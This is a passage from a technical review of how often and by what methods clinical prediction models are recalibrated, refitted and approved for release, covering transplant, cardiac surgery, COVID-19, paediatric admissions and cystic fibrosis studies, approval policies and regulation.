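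In the paper's tables, refitting less often gave better results. As the interval between refits grew from one quarter to eight, the c-statistic rose from 0.570 to 0.601, the calibration slope rose from 0.021 to 0.570 and the Brier score improved. This contradicts the abstract's claim that more frequent updating gave better Brier scores, ranking and calibration "regardless of update strategy". The claim is broadly right for recalibration, where the Brier score worsened slightly from 0.113 to 0.114 as the interval grew.

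### Why closed testing did not rescue the refits

Closed testing, which is meant to prevent unnecessary refits, did so only on some schedules. When each of 24 quarterly reviews used one quarter of data, it changed the model 12 times. Five of those changes were refits, which probably caused most of the slope's deterioration.

With a two-quarter window and quarterly reviews, Schnellinger and colleagues found that closed testing changed the model eight times and never chose a refit, and the slope rose to 0.766. With a four-quarter window, the procedure again chose five refits, and the slope fell to 0.572. More data gave the tests more power to detect that the simpler models were slightly wrong, but a 15-parameter refit was still too noisy to improve on them.

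Neither closed testing nor the refit had a better Brier score than recalibration in any setting. Schnellinger and colleagues caution that recalibration may do less well where the predictors' effects change more.

### The missing year

The schedule that Schnellinger and colleagues tested could not have worked in real time. They used patients transplanted in the first quarter of 2010 to update the model for patients in the second quarter. But the outcome was death within a year of transplant, so the registry would not have had complete outcomes for the first group until the end of March 2011. The updated model could have been ready for the second quarter of 2011 at the earliest, a year later than in the study.

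When mortality is falling steadily, this delay matters more than the choice between monthly and quarterly updates. In the calculation above, the delay would triple the lowest expected loss for a new intercept, from 0.0004 to 0.0012. Updating would still be much better than keeping the old model, which has a loss of about 0.007, but the study's results for recalibration are probably somewhat too favourable.

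### Yearly recalibration against continuous updating

The Manchester heart surgery study compared yearly recalibration with a Bayesian update after every operation. The Bayesian model changed about 1,000 times a year, but each update drew on data from about 3,300 patients, including roughly 130 deaths. A single year had only about 40 deaths, enough to adjust an intercept but too few to refit a model with EuroSCORE's predictors.

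Jenkins and colleagues found that calibration differed little between the two overall, but more in individual years. The Bayesian model was well calibrated on average in every year, while the yearly model was miscalibrated in 2015 and the locked model in 2014. The Bayesian model's c-statistic rose from 0.72 in 2012 to 0.84 in 2018, while the other models' c-statistics stayed between 0.67 and 0.75 in 2017 and 2018. Recalibration could not have produced that improvement, because it doesn't change how patients are ranked within a year.

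Jenkins and colleagues also tried to avoid updating by letting the intercept follow a straight line over time. They estimated the trend from 2009 to 2011, when 92 patients died, and extended it to mid-2019. That was too few deaths to project a trend reliably over the next seven years. The model did worst on every measure, and its calibration intercept was −0.69, which means it greatly overestimated risk.

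### Windows during the COVID-19 pandemic

The best window might be shorter when conditions change quickly. Stark's Leiden master's thesis, *Dynamic updating of survival prediction models in a pandemic setting* (2024), tested this on patients admitted to four Dutch hospitals with COVID-19. The model used seven variables to predict death or admission to intensive care within 28 days. Stark fitted it to 621 patients from the first wave, 284 of whom had the outcome, and updated it during the second wave after every 50, 100 or 150 events. Each update used the data since the last one, either alone or with up to four weeks of older data.

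The table shows the scaled Brier score, which compares the model with one that has no predictors. Higher is better, and 0 means no improvement.

| Update | Older data added | Every 50 events | Every 100 events | Every 150 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.125 | 0.126 | 0.102 |
| Baseline rate only | None | 0.122 | 0.144 | 0.144 |
| Baseline rate only | 4 weeks | 0.158 | 0.154 | 0.145 |
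| Full refit | None | 0.112 | 0.146 | 0.149 |
| Full refit | 4 weeks | 0.154 | 0.164 | 0.157 |
| Bayesian | None | 0.146 | 0.144 | 0.127 |
| Bayesian | 4 weeks | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.119 |

In the first column, with 50 events and no older data, both the refit and the new baseline rate scored below the locked model's 0.125. These are two exceptions to Stark's conclusion that updating always beat the locked model.

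Adding four weeks of older data to updates made every 50 events tripled the average number of events per update to 157, and both methods then performed clearly better. Some of this gain came from more complete outcomes. Stark ended each patient's follow-up at the date of the update, so an update without older data missed the later events of recently admitted patients. Four weeks of older data covers the full 28 days of follow-up. Older data did not help the Bayesian model, because its prior already included earlier information and adding the data again would have counted some patients twice.

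The thesis provides weaker evidence about the update interval. Stark reports that the Bayesian model did worse with less frequent updates. Its score fell from 0.146 with the shortest interval to 0.127 with the longest, but the locked model's score also fell, from 0.125 to 0.102, because the test patients were different. Bayesian updating therefore improved on the locked model by 0.021 with the shortest interval and 0.025 with the longest, while the refit with four weeks of older data improved on it by 0.029 and 0.055. The forgetting factor was 0.9 per update on every schedule, so with less frequent updates the Bayesian model also discounted old data more slowly.

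During the same pandemic, Levy and colleagues updated a model after every 500 patients, using a window of the most recent 2,000. They chose the window size using sample-size formulas and a search for the size that worked best. About 11% of patients died, so each window included roughly 220 deaths, about 55 of them new since the previous update.

### Weekly to yearly retraining in busy hospitals

Large hospitals can retrain complex models often if outcomes arrive quickly. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia to simulate ten retraining schedules over five years. Their model combined several machine-learning methods to predict at triage whether a child would need admission.

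The researchers added up each day's predicted probabilities and compared the total with the number of children admitted, which was about 38 a day.

| Retraining | Bed error per day | c-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 | 0.843 |
| Fortnightly | 2.61 | 0.843 |
| Monthly | 2.73 | 0.844 |
| Every two months | 2.88 | 0.841 |
| Quarterly | 3.69 | 0.842 |
| Half-yearly | 3.53 | 0.840 |
| Yearly | 4.08 | 0.837 |
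| Every two years | 3.94 | 0.831 |
| Every three years | 5.86 | 0.843 |
| Never | 7.69 | 0.822 |

Weekly retraining caused no visible harm, and monthly retraining performed almost as well with a quarter of the computing. The hospital had about 5,700 visits and 1,150 admissions a month, far more events than are available for most clinical models, and outcomes were known soon after each prediction. The advantage of frequent retraining grew after early 2022, when COVID-19 spread widely in Western Australia.

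The bed errors probably measure bias over several days more than the accuracy of daily forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated model with the reported Brier score of 0.113 would miss the daily total by about 3.7 beds by chance, which is more than the error reported for weekly retraining. Overestimates on some days may have partly cancelled out underestimates on others.

At another Perth hospital, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found no benefit from retraining quarterly instead of half-yearly. The c-statistics were 0.892 and 0.893. Average bed errors were 4.48 with quarterly retraining and 4.02 with half-yearly retraining, compared with 7.42 for the locked model. (The paper's abstract swaps the two errors for the retrained models.)

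The training window probably explains why the retraining interval made so little difference. Each retraining used all the data since 2016, so a new quarter made up 12% of the training data at first and 3% by the end. Bed errors rose during the simulation even with retraining, and Williams and colleagues suggest that the old data may have masked recent changes. A shorter window, or a separate recalibration on recent visits, might have helped.

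A fixed schedule can also work over a long period when data are plentiful. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which has about 550,000 acute hospitalisations a year, recalibrates its mortality model annually, according to *Risk-Adjusting Mortality in the Nationwide Veterans Affairs Healthcare System*.

Accuracy is only one consideration in choosing a schedule. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) weighs the consequences of mistakes against the burden of retraining, which includes staff time, data cleaning and the risk of deploying a new model. At Perth Children's Hospital, retraining took about five minutes on a powerful computer, so checking and releasing each new version would probably take more work than computing it.

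### Updating when performance slips

A hospital can instead monitor the model continuously and update it only when its performance declines. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020) describes a system of this kind developed by Sharon Davis, Michael Matheny and colleagues, and calls fixed schedules inefficient and sometimes harmful. The system works in four steps:

1. After each outcome, it slightly adjusts a curve that relates predicted risks to observed outcomes.
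2. It uses the curve to estimate how far each new prediction is from being well calibrated.
3. It compares recent errors with earlier ones in a window that grows while the errors are stable. If recent errors are significantly larger, it raises an alarm and drops the older data.
4. It offers the remaining patients as data for an update.

The alarm therefore determines how much past data to use as well as when to update. In simulations, the detector identified drift accurately, and most of the patients it selected came from after the drift began. Davis's doctoral dissertation, *Stabilizing Calibration of Clinical Prediction Models in Non-Stationary Environments*, combines the detector with the resampling test described earlier, which determines whether to recalibrate or refit the model.

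The sooner the hospital detects a change, the fewer patients it has seen since the change. Their data may be enough to estimate a new intercept but not to refit the model.

Simple triggers can also respond to chance. Suppose the transplant registry updated its model whenever the calibration intercept was more than 0.1 from 0. A perfectly calibrated model would set off this trigger about 47% of the time with one quarter of data and about 4% of the time with eight quarters. A threshold is useful only if the monitoring window holds enough events to measure performance that precisely.

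### Ten years of cystic fibrosis data

Tanner and colleagues applied both approaches to a model of five-year survival in cystic fibrosis. They used 74,338 annual reviews of 9,933 people in the UK registry, of whom 2,058 died or had a transplant. The proactive system considered Bayesian updates every year, with forgetting factors from 0.7 to 1. The reactive system recalibrated or refitted the model only after one of these triggers:

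- The c-statistic fell by at least 2%.
- The Brier score rose by at least 0.01.
- The calibration intercept or slope was more than 0.1 from its ideal value.
- A new predictor became available.

| Year of updating | Proactive decision | Reactive trigger | Reactive decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Calibration intercept | Recalibrate |
| 2 | Update, factor 0.7 | c-statistic and slope | Refit |
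| 3 | Update, factor 0.8 | New predictors | Refit |
| 4 | Update, factor 1.0 | None | Keep |
| 5 | Update, factor 1.0 | None | Keep |
| 6 | Update, factor 0.8 | None | Keep |
| 7 | Update, factor 0.7 | None | Keep |
| 8 | Update, factor 1.0 | New predictors | Refit |
| 9 | Update, factor 0.7 | New predictors | Refit |
| 10 | Update, factor 0.7 | Calibration intercept | Refit (the text says recalibrate) |

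The proactive system changed the model nine times and the reactive one six times. The reactive changes were usually larger. In years 4 to 7, when only the proactive system was updating, the reactive model was slightly better calibrated. Lowering the reactive thresholds, so that smaller declines led to an update, made the calibration intercept worse.

Tanner and colleagues conclude that both systems beat the locked model in most years, based on held-out patients from the same year as the update data. A harder test is to apply each year's model to the following year's data, before the next update. On this test, from the second year on, the proactive system's calibration intercept was on average 0.12 away from 0, the same as the locked model's. The reactive system's was 0.06 away, compared with 0.15 for its own locked model.

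These results favour the reactive system but don't show that waiting for a trigger caused the difference, because the two systems also used different updating methods. The proactive system might have done better with refits. Adding new predictors did not always improve calibration. In year 8, the reactive refit moved the calibration intercept from 0.03 to 0.15, further from the ideal value of 0.

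Even the following year's data were an easy test. Each dataset followed people for five years, so consecutive datasets shared four years of follow-up and many of the same deaths. In practice, a model updated with outcomes to the end of 2011 would make predictions for people seen in 2012, but the following year's data in the study came from people seen in 2007. The study shows how the two systems make decisions, but not how accurate their predictions would have been for patients at the time.

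### Combining a schedule with alerts

A hospital can update a model both on a schedule and in response to falling performance. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* describes a plan for a laboratory model that screens bacteria for antibiotic resistance. The laboratory will retrain the model every six months, and immediately if any of four performance measures falls below its target. Each retraining adds the new samples to the existing ones, so the dataset is not small even when two retrainings are close together.

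The targets are close to the performance the researchers observed in 2026. If the targets equal the model's true performance, each measure will fall below its target about half the time by chance alone. Setting lower targets, or requiring a measure to stay below its target for several checks, would prevent many needless retrainings. As another safeguard, the plan allows the release of a retrained model only if it ranks recent held-out samples at least as well as the current one.

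## Testing each update before release

The laboratory plans to test retrained models on held-out samples, but chance can still affect the results. Under the laboratory's release rule, a retrained model that is really no better than the current one would pass about half the time.

### More reviews, more false approvals

A stricter hospital might approve an update only if a statistical test finds it better, with a 5% chance of error. Suppose it reviews one candidate a year for five years, each on new patients, and no candidate is truly better than the current model. The probability of at least one false approval is

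1 − 0.95⁵ = 0.23

With quarterly reviews over the same five years, it is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

Under the laboratory's rule, five such reviews would produce at least one false approval about 97% of the time. These figures apply to candidates exactly as good as the current model. Clearly worse candidates pass less often.

As with repeated closed testing, dividing the 5% equally among the 20 quarterly reviews (0.25% each) would restore the overall limit but require a much larger test sample. In the transplant example, a candidate with exactly the right new intercept needs about 1,450 test patients to have an 80% chance of passing a test of log loss at the 5% level, and about 3,100 at the 0.25% level. Collecting 1,450 patients would take the registry more than nine months, and collecting 3,100 would take about 20 months, with a further year in each case before the outcomes were known.

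A new intercept needs only 70 patients for its benefit to offset the noise it adds, so waiting for proof that it helps would usually do more harm than good. Strict tests make more sense for full refits.

### How small losses add up

Some approval rules allow an update to be slightly worse in some respects. Tanner and colleagues' rule, for example, allows a margin such as 0.01 on the c-statistic. If ten updates in a row each used the whole margin, the c-statistic could fall from 0.80 to 0.70 without any update breaking the rule.

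Trialists call this gradual decline "bio-creep". A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug then becomes the standard for the next trial, treatment can get a little worse each time.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated the same problem for prediction models. They measured sensitivity, the share of patients with the event whom the model flags, and specificity, the share of patients without the event whom it leaves unflagged. An update was acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one rose. They compared six policies:

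| Policy | What a candidate must show | Limit on bad approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing, because the first model stays in use | No updates, so none |
| Blind | Nothing, because every candidate passes | None |
| Reset | Acceptable compared with the current model | None over a series |
| Baseline | Acceptable compared with the first model | None over a series |
| BAC | Acceptable compared with every model approved so far | An average of 0.2 within a window of 15 time points |
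| BABR | As for BAC | Rises as the developer proves real improvements |

BAC ("bad approval count") compares each candidate with the approved models from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. If performance drops slightly over a series of updates, a candidate eventually fails the comparison with an older, better model. Each candidate's tests use part of an error allowance, and that part becomes available again once the candidate leaves the window. BABR also enlarges the allowance whenever an approved model proves better than the previous benchmark.

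The next table gives sensitivity. The first two columns of results are for the model in use at the end of the simulation, and the last two are averages over the whole simulation. Results for specificity were similar, except that the gap between policies was smaller in the third simulation.

| Policy | Candidates slowly worsen | Candidates improve, then fluctuate | Refits on growing data | Large improvements |
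|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.574 | 0.682 |
| Blind | Not reported | 0.711 | 0.922 | 0.790 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.840 | 0.771 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.845 | 0.779 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.825 | 0.757 |

In the first simulation, each candidate was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one candidate to the next. Reset approved about ten models, counting the original, and performance fell by about 7 points on both measures. Baseline prevented this by comparing candidates with the first model. In the second simulation, however, the first model was too easy to beat once the model had improved, and Baseline approved 43 models, many of them worse than the one they replaced.

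Frequent updating worked better in the last two simulations. When the developer kept refitting the model on a growing dataset, the candidates were usually better, and approving all of them gave the highest average performance. The cautious policies performed worse at first but caught up by the end, when every policy that allowed updates had a sensitivity of at least 0.95.

BAC and BABR guarantee their limits only if the patient population stays the same. In another simulation, conditions changed so that candidates looked better at certain times but were worse on average. The model under BAC finished with a sensitivity of 0.633, compared with 0.773 for the locked model. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such guarantees don't hold when the data change over time. This is a serious limitation for hospitals that update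 because of drift. The regret guarantees for Bayesian logistic revision allow for drift, but they limit only the average loss.

Feng and colleagues also found that no automatic policy could limit errors indefinitely without giving up many good updates. They suggest a full expert review every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

### Using the same test patients again

Test data are expensive, so a developer may use one test set for many updates. The results then influence what the developer tries next. After enough attempts, the model can fit chance patterns in the test patients' data even though the developer never trained it on them.

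In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer who did this deliberately. The starting model was the true one, so any change made it worse. The developer altered the coefficients of irrelevant predictors one at a time and, whenever a change passed the test, moved that coefficient further in the same direction. The developer tested 50 changes on the same 100 observations, with a 10% error rate for each test.

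At least one harmful change passed the tests in 75% of 400 simulations. By the end, the test results indicated that the c-statistic had risen by at least 0.02, but it had fallen by an average of 0.025.

The researchers' remedy is to tell the developer only whether each change passed, and to correct for every series of proposals that could follow from those answers. There is one possible first proposal, two possible second proposals (one after a pass and one after a failure), four possible third proposals, and so on. For T tests, the total is

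2ᵀ − 1

For 15 tests, this number is 32,767. Dividing a 10% error allowance equally among all 32,767 would leave about 0.0003% for each, so only a very large improvement could pass.

Feng and colleagues make the correction less severe in two ways. When an update passes, its share of the allowance goes to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive versions of a model, because similar versions tend to make the same mistakes. Their most effective procedure requires the developer to write an updating plan in advance. The closer the actual updates are to that plan, the easier it is for good ones to pass.

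They tried the procedures on 15 possible updates and 800 test observations, with a model that the developer refitted as data accumulated. Equal division approved two updates on average, and the final c-statistic was 0.75. The procedure with a written plan approved an average of 5.5, for a final c-statistic of 0.80. In the simulation with the deliberately overfitting developer, all the corrected procedures kept the probability of a harmful approval to 10%.

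Hospitals can avoid reusing test data by testing each update on new patients' data before adding that data to the training set, as they would during a warm-up period. Errors from repeated reviews still accumulate.

### BRIDGE: choosing and judging on different patients

A hospital with few patients may not want to reserve a separate test set. Sunaryono (2026), in *BRIDGE*, proposes a way to use the same patients for both choosing and testing an update, without judging any candidate on the patients used to choose it. In the standard version, 630 patients serve to fit the underlying models and another 1,800 to choose and judge an update:

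1. Split the 1,800 patients into three equal groups, called folds.
2. Choose the best candidate on two folds and compare it with the current model on the third. Repeat until each fold has served once as the test.
3. Combine the three comparisons and resample them 20,000 times to see how much the gain varies by chance.
4. Approve an update only if the 5th percentile of these gains is above 0.005, or half a percentage point.

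After an approval, the procedure chooses the final version again on all three folds.

Sunaryono compared BRIDGE with a naive rule that chooses the best candidate and approves it if it beats the current model on the same data. Sunaryono then tested each approved update on a separate set of patients and counted it as a false improvement if it was no better than the current model.

The clinical test used existing records for 12 tasks, including predicting deaths in intensive care and identifying people with diabetes. Each task was repeated 200 times with different random samples. The test measured net benefit, counting one true positive as worth four false positives. The other data came from simulation and from public collections, mostly non-medical, and were scored with a different accuracy measure. In the table, a "useful" update had a true gain of more than half a point.

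| Data | False improvements among approvals, naive rule | False improvements among approvals, BRIDGE | Useful updates approved per 100 decisions, naive rule | Useful updates approved per 100 decisions, BRIDGE | Useful updates lost with BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 clinical tasks | 20.0% | 0% | 62.4 | 49.9 | 20% |
| 11 new datasets | 19.1% | 1.1% | 59.5 | 24.9 | 58% |
| 1,400 simulated tasks | 20.7% | 1.7% | 59.2 | 32.8 | 45% |
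| 39 supporting datasets | 12.5% | 0.5% | 58.1 | 29.1 | 50% |
| 14 further datasets | 25.6% | 1.0% | 41.2 | 14.1 | 66% |

BRIDGE blocked nearly all the false improvements, but it also rejected between a fifth and two-thirds of the useful updates that the naive rule approved.

Naive approvals were more likely to be false when the apparent gain was small. Of those with a gain of half a point or less, 38% to 64% were false, depending on the data, compared with 0% to 4% of those with a gain above 2 points. A hospital could therefore avoid many bad updates by ignoring very small gains.

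The clinical result is weaker than the fall from 20.0% to 0% suggests. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all the naive rule's false improvements were in two US health surveys. When Sunaryono treated the sources as the unit of analysis, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). An earlier run on the same tasks, using a different measure, had also failed one of its preset criteria. With balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, false improvements were rare under both rules (0.3% for the naive rule and 0.4% for BRIDGE).

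Part of the gain came from correcting a mismatch in the current model, which flagged patients only above a risk of 50%, although the net benefit calculation assumed a threshold of 20%. The approved updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, which added about 91 true positives and 197 false positives.

Simpler rules did almost as well on the clinical tasks. Choosing an update on one part of the data and testing it on the rest also gave no false improvements, with 41 to 46 useful updates per 100 decisions. Choosing the candidate afresh in each split and applying a *t*-test gave 0.4% false improvements and 56 useful updates per 100, more than BRIDGE. The results therefore support separating the choice of an update from its evaluation more than they support BRIDGE in particular.

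BRIDGE also evaluates only yes-or-no predictions, so a hospital that uses the predicted risks themselves would need a version based on log loss or calibration. It evaluates each update separately, without limiting errors across a series of updates, and Sunaryono excludes drift from its scope.

### When the model changes the outcomes

All these tests assume that recorded outcomes are the right target for predictions. But if doctors act on a model's predictions, the outcomes partly reflect their actions. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, give the example of a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. A model predicts a higher risk for patients on the drug, so doctors take them off it. If an analyst then refits the model to the patients' original prescriptions and their later outcomes, the drug looks safer than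 it is.

Some invented numbers show why testing doesn't catch the mistake. Suppose patients have a 30% risk if they stay on the drug and a 10% risk if they stop. The original model correctly predicts 30% for patients on the drug, and doctors stop it for 80% of them. The admission rate among patients who were on the drug at the time of prediction is then

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 10% = 14%

A refit lowers the prediction from 30% to 14%. The new prediction is more accurate for new patients treated under the old model, so the refit passes the test. After its release, doctors see a risk of 14% and leave patients on the drug, so the true risk returns to 30%.

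More patients would only make the 14% estimate more precise. Fresh test sets, BRIDGE and closed testing would not help either, because the old model would have affected the outcomes in their data.

Repeated refits can make the predictions alternate indefinitely. In this example, the next refit would return to 30%, doctors would stop the drug again, and the one after that would give 14%. Liley and colleagues write h(r) for the risk patients have after doctors see a prediction of r, so each refit replaces r with h(r). Because higher predictions lead to more treatment, h(r) falls as r rises, so r = h(r) at exactly one value. If doctors respond so strongly that h(r) falls by a point or more for each extra point of r near that value, the predictions end up alternating between two values.

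If doctors respond less strongly, the predictions can settle. Suppose doctors stop the drug for a share of patients equal to twice the predicted risk, so 60% of them when the prediction is 30%. Successive refits would then predict 18%, 23% and 21%, and settle at about 21%. This prediction is accurate only while doctors keep responding to it in the same way. It equals neither the risk of staying on the drug nor the risk of stopping it.

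These calculations assume that each refit uses only the newest outcomes and estimates them perfectly. Liley and colleagues suggest three kinds of solution: modelling the treatments explicitly, controlling how doctors intervene, or keeping a "hold-out" group of patients whose doctors don't see the predictions. Outcomes in the hold-out group would show the risk without the model's influence. But those patients would lose any benefit from the model, and if the group were small, the update would again be estimated from too few events.

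Past outcomes can also mislead when a hospital is about to change its methods. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) imagine a model of cancer recurrence developed at Hospital A. It is miscalibrated at Hospital B, whose pathologists assess tumours differently, so researchers recalibrate it there. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's methods, the original model will be better for its future patients, but a test on its past patients would still favour the recalibrated model.

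Swaminathan and colleagues recommend finding out why a model is miscalibrated before adjusting it. They accept that a full explanation may be impossible and that a partial one still helps. A hospital can at least ask whether treatments, tests or definitions have changed recently or will change soon. Waiting for a full explanation would do harm if the current predictions were far too high or too low.

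### Rules for planned updates

In a 2019 discussion paper, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed approving changes in advance. Manufacturers would list the changes they expected to make and explain how they would check them. Feng and colleagues pointed out that the paper gave no specific design for those checks.

The FDA's December 2024 final guidance on predetermined change control plans recommends that each plan describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The protocol should cover data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. The guidance sets no standard update interval or minimum number of patients, so manufacturers have to justify their own.

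The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows planned changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider specified at the first conformity assessment and included in the technical documentation do not count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new assessment under the Act. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs affect the data a system later learns from, which is close to the problem Liley and colleagues describe. The Act does not prescribe an update method or frequency. Medical device law applies separately and has its own conformity assessments.

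China is stricter, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. Its regulator does not allow a device to keep learning while in use. A manufacturer that retrains a model on new data must submit it again if its performance differs significantly from that of the last registered version. Small test sets rarely show significant differences, so the number of test patients could affect whether an update needs review.
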